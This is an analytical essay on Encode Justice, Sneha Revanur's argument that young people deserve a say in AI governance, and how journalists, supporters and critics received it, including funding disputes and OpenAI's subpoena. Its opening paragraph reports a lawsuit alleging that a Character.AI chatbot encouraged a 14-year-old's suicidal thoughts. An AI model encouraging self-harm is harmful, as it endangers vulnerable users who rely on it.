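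Young people mostly appear in this coalition through their parents. In late 2024, Encode called for stronger protections after a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide. She alleges that a chatbot from Character.AI encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Garcia has at least as strong a claim to speak about that case as any student activist. But a bereaved parent has much more authority on chatbots than on whether a 17-year-old wants AI development to slow down.

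### Do young people share Encode's priorities?

More than 1,100 children in 49 countries took part in a consultation on AI governance that the UN Human Rights Office, the children's rights group 5Rights and others coordinated. Their biggest concern, named by 68%, was that algorithms amplify fake information, according to Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026). They thought AI companies had the greatest responsibility for making AI safe.

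This supports what Encode was hearing two years earlier. When Quach asked about young people's concerns, Billen named deepfakes and disinformation first. Nine of the 22 recommendations in AI 2030, the largest group, are about trust and human connection. Despite the weaknesses of the classroom workshops, Encode seems to have understood this worry well.

The consultation can't show how common the worry is among all children. It covered an average of only about 22 children per country, and those who took part may have been unusually interested in AI governance. Save the Children doesn't give the wording of the question, a breakdown by age, or the figures for other worries, so it is unclear whether the children could choose catastrophic risk or where they would have ranked it.

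Smaller youth projects have also concentrated on everyday uses of AI. At a 2025 forum in Toronto on chatbots, young participants called for better design, stronger safeguards and more involvement of users, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025). Social Tech Trust's *Don't Build AI Without Us* (2026), a manifesto from a British youth forum, is about using AI to widen opportunity. Chatbots are a large part of teenagers' lives, and the Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* cites a 2025 report by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. But adults often choose the subject of such projects. Participants in a forum about chatbots will talk about chatbots, so their silence on loss of control is weak evidence that they don't care about it.

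Encode's own priorities have moved further from these everyday concerns. Of the eight recent wins on its website, three are state laws on frontier AI and a fourth is the defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws. Two more concern AI in nuclear weapons and research on the reliability of military AI, and another concerns OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act deals mainly with a harm that young people often mention. None is chiefly about fake information, the children's top worry. (A list of wins partly reflects what legislators were willing to pass. Rules about false information also raise free speech problems, which Encode's general counsel looks for in every child safety bill that its allies propose.)

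Revanur could fairly reply that catastrophic risk matters to young people whether or not they put it first. She dismissed the most serious risks until she had used ChatGPT every day. If she is right about those risks now, Encode may be serving young people's interests better than if it followed their current priorities. That would justify its work on frontier AI, but it would not entitle Encode to tell a legislator that young people had asked for that work.

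## How have others received the argument?

Journalists have mostly repeated Revanur's argument about her generation, and her opponents have mostly ignored it. Public reaction has focused far more on Revanur herself, the donors who fund Encode, and the bills it backs. The closest thing to a direct rebuttal comes from readers' comments on a blog.

### Journalists mostly agreed with her

TIME responded favorably to the argument in its 2023 profile of Revanur, remarking that her generation had grown up immersed in technology and that it "only makes sense that they also have a say in regulating it". This reason is closer to the exposure claim than to the reason Revanur gave in the same article, which was that young people will inherit AI's effects.

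The Ink's *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"* (2024) described Encode's members as part of the generation that would have to deal with AI's immediate effects and its later disruption. Seven months later, The Ink went further and wrote that Revanur was organising young people because "they've got the most at stake". Revanur seldom makes that comparison herself, and the newsletter made it without considering any other age group.

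Chabria adopted the argument most fully, in her September 2025 column supporting SB 53. She urged readers to listen to young people like Revanur, who she said have the knowledge to understand AI and "a real stake in getting it right". To make her main case for the bill, she compared building frontier AI to lighting a gas stove and leaving on vacation, and SB 53 to a smoke alarm. But that case applies to people of any age, so a reader could reject the generational argument and still support the bill.

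### What the Greta Thunberg comparison gets right and wrong

In May 2023 Politico called Revanur the closest thing the movement to rein in AI had to Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist who began protesting alone outside her country's parliament at 15. The comparison was about Revanur herself, who was also a charismatic teenager willing to condemn the people in charge. Drollette used the label in the title of his interview, and The Hindu repeated it in India. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* later reported that Revanur had told Politico the label was accurate, but Politico's article contains no such remark.

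The comparison to Thunberg is apt in one respect. Thunberg asked people to listen because she had moral standing as a child who would live with a problem adults had made, not because she knew more than climate scientists. The inheritance claim gives Revanur the same kind of standing, and a listener can accept it without thinking that she knows more about AI than engineers do.

In 2023, Politico compared Revanur's group, Encode, to the youth movements on climate and gun control, but noted that no youth movement on technology had matched their scope or power. Although Politico thought this was starting to change, Encode never became a movement on that scale. At the time, Encode had sent a polite letter and planned to endorse a presidential candidate, whereas young climate activists had confronted Senator Dianne Feinstein in her office.

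The comparison fails badly as a description of Encode's current work, because a group that co-sponsors a bill has to accept compromises. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, among other changes. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally, instead of requiring them to publish those assessments. Encode continued to support the bill after these changes.

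A protester can refuse bargains like these and may lose moral authority by accepting them. Revanur has come to see timing and restraint as part of an advocate's job. She told 80,000 Hours that politics is "really all about sequencing" and that advocates can make things worse by pushing for something too aggressive too soon, as SB 1047 might have been.

### Supporters cared more about results

Some people in AI safety welcomed AI 2030 in 2024 because young people had led it, since there had been little youth activism on AI. Their welcome was partly a response to Revanur's argument. The emphasis had changed by 2026, when Qureshi introduced her interview with a quotation from Revanur about building political power and mentioned Revanur's youth mainly to show how early she had started.

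Lea-Ann Tratten, a lobbyist, told Chabria that California lawmakers used to dismiss Encode with a "who are you, you're nothing" attitude but now gave it "an equal seat at the table" with the technology companies. Encode had hired Tratten the year before, during the fight over SB 1047, so she had an interest in praising it, but she was also in a good position to see the change. Chabria credited the group's progress to persistence. On this account, lawmakers were responding to an effective lobby, which doesn't suggest that they had come to think young people were owed a seat.

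The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, was fond of Encode Justice and a little amused by it. In his Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047*, he recommended the group to documentary-makers as "an inspiring human interest story" and said he could hardly imagine how good this would look on the members' college applications. He did not discuss whether young people have more at stake.

Alexander reported a poll whose wording supporters and opponents of SB 1047 had agreed on, after an earlier poll by opponents had described the bill in loaded terms. It found that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among both young and old. This makes SB 1047 look more like a popular measure that a youth group happened to co-sponsor than a demand from one generation.

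### Opponents attacked the group and its money

Chabria reports that an unnamed person in Sacramento called Revanur and her colleagues "backpack kids". The insult does not address Revanur's argument and, unlike the comparison to Thunberg, implies that their youth is a reason to ignore them.

Opponents of SB 1047 criticized other aspects of the campaign for the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, mocked the bill's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a lot about existential risk from AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer, complained that Encode had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that they knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. His complaint raises a fair question about whether Encode's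 allies shared its goals, but it has no bearing on what young people are owed.

Conservative critics have focused on donors. InfluenceWatch, a right-of-centre website that profiles advocacy groups, describes Encode Justice as pushing for "governance and censorship" of AI and points to its early funding from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Revanur had herself named the Omidyar Network as her main funder in the 2023 Politico interview. The charge of censorship is weaker, because the campaigns InfluenceWatch lists are about audits, transparency and limits on surveillance, none of which would stop anyone from speaking.

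The Washington Examiner made a more detailed case in March 2026. Encode had supported a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety and child protection plans. The White House called the bill "unfixable". Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of the bill's Republican sponsor, paid for a poll that found broad support, and then cited the poll in mass text messages to Utah voters. The newspaper traced $125,000 of Encode's 2024 income to Hopelab, part of Omidyar's network, and $100,000 to the Heising-Simons Foundation, which a Democratic megadonor and her husband run. Some of the newspaper's other evidence was thin, such as treating the pronouns on employees' LinkedIn profiles as a sign of progressive politics.

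Adam Billen replied that Encode is nonpartisan and works with anyone who shares its goals, citing its work with Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Encode also names donors whose concerns are harder to place on the left or right, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies.

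Donors may well influence which problems an advocacy group works on, so who funds Encode matters to whether it speaks for young people. But its funding doesn't affect Revanur's claim that young people have the most at stake because they will live with the results of AI the longest.

### OpenAI's subpoena was about Elon Musk

The best-known attack on Encode came from OpenAI and did not concern Revanur's argument about young people. In August 2025, while legislators were negotiating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself, according to Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

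At the time, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit company. Encode had filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outside party) supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode and any communications with him or with Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI (Zvi quotes the list in *OpenAI #15*). It also asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53.

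Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit and its failure to disclose its funding fully raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with the company's commercial competitors, and that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the company's critics of dodging the question of "who is really funding them" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

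Revanur told Chabria that the suspicion was "ridiculous and baseless" and that Encode had no affiliation with Musk beyond filing the brief. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October it had heard nothing more, according to Goldman.

Encode had taken Musk's side in court, so OpenAI had some reason to ask whether it was connected to him. OpenAI's demand for everything Calvin had written privately about a state bill is much harder to justify on those grounds. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

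In 2026 Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the episode with OpenAI had been stressful but also an "exciting validation" of how far Encode had come. She said that many OpenAI employees had offered support and that relations with the company had improved. Her interviewer suggested that Encode's public statement at the time, which called OpenAI's concerns about collusion reasonable, read like an attempt to appease the company. Revanur answered that she had wanted to expose the incident without ruling out working with OpenAI later.

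In 2025, Revanur defended Encode to Chabria as a "balanced, objective, thoughtful third party" acting as a watchdog, and did not rely on its youth. A watchdog needs to be independent, so people can reasonably ask who funds Encode.

### The few direct criticisms

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten, commenting on Alexander's post, objected to the demand for youth seats. One quoted a letter, apparently the one from May 2023, which offered the signatories' "young leaders" for boards in government and at leading AI companies. The reader called this "mercenary", compared it to asking for "a cushy board job", and pointed out that Thunberg's main demand was to stop burning fossil fuels. The reader also asked why anyone would choose a young activist over a researcher as experienced as Paul Christiano.

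The accusation that Revanur's group mainly wanted board jobs fits poorly with AI 2030, its later and most detailed platform, which does not ask for any. A board with more than 20 members can also include both a researcher and a student. But the objection about expertise is a good one, because having a lot to lose from AI does not qualify someone to assess it. When a letter's signatories propose themselves for the job, it is fair to ask what they would contribute.

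The same reader accused Encode Justice of adopting worries about AI only once they were fashionable, long after others had written thousands of pages about existential risk. Revanur's own account of how ChatGPT changed her mind largely supports this. Another reader scorned teenagers who think they can bring about utopia "by yelling slogans really hard". These few comments on one blog can't show what opponents of AI regulation think in general.

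A more substantial reply would be that AI's benefits to the young outweigh its risks, so Revanur's generation would lose the most from the slow, cautious approach she favours. No prominent critic appears to have published that reply to her. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* comes fairly close, since it says companies should assess both risks and benefits for young people. But it proposes this as part of a policy on protecting minors and does not dispute anyone's claim to a say in governing AI.

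One likely reason for the silence is that the argument is easy to accept. Google published a guest post by Dan Lawes, the head of a British youth organisation, which says young people should be involved in AI's "design and governance" (Lawes (2026), in *The Future Report*). A company can agree with that and still oppose a particular bill. An opponent of SB 53 therefore had much more to gain from questioning the bill or its backers than from arguing with a college student about her generation's future.

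### Similar arguments elsewhere

Other young activists now make the same case without mentioning Revanur. In *I grew up on Zoom and social media* (Chicago Sun-Times, 2026), Kashyap Rajesh, a 19-year-old student, supported an Illinois bill requiring safety plans and independent audits of frontier AI companies. "More than anyone else, my generation will experience the ramifications of whatever AI becomes," he wrote. Revanur usually cites social media as a case where young people lived with the harm while adults delayed, and Rajesh cited both social media and fossil fuels. He belongs to Design It For Us, which signed the 2023 letter with Encode Justice, so he may have met the argument through that circle, though it is obvious enough that he could have thought of it himself.

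The United Nations also used similar wording for a youth summit on AI, held at its New York headquarters in August 2026. The event description began, "Young people will live longest with the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence." This is a modest form of the inheritance claim, but there is no evidence that it came from Revanur or Encode.

Speakers at the summit gave other reasons for listening to young people. Tonga's representative wanted governments to treat them as "informed partners" in shaping the digital future, not merely as users or people who need protection. A technology consultant, in a talk mostly about how nonprofits can adopt AI responsibly, said that young people have a "non-corrupted voice". The programme ended with a document in which the young participants stated their views, but it gave them no power over any government's decisions.
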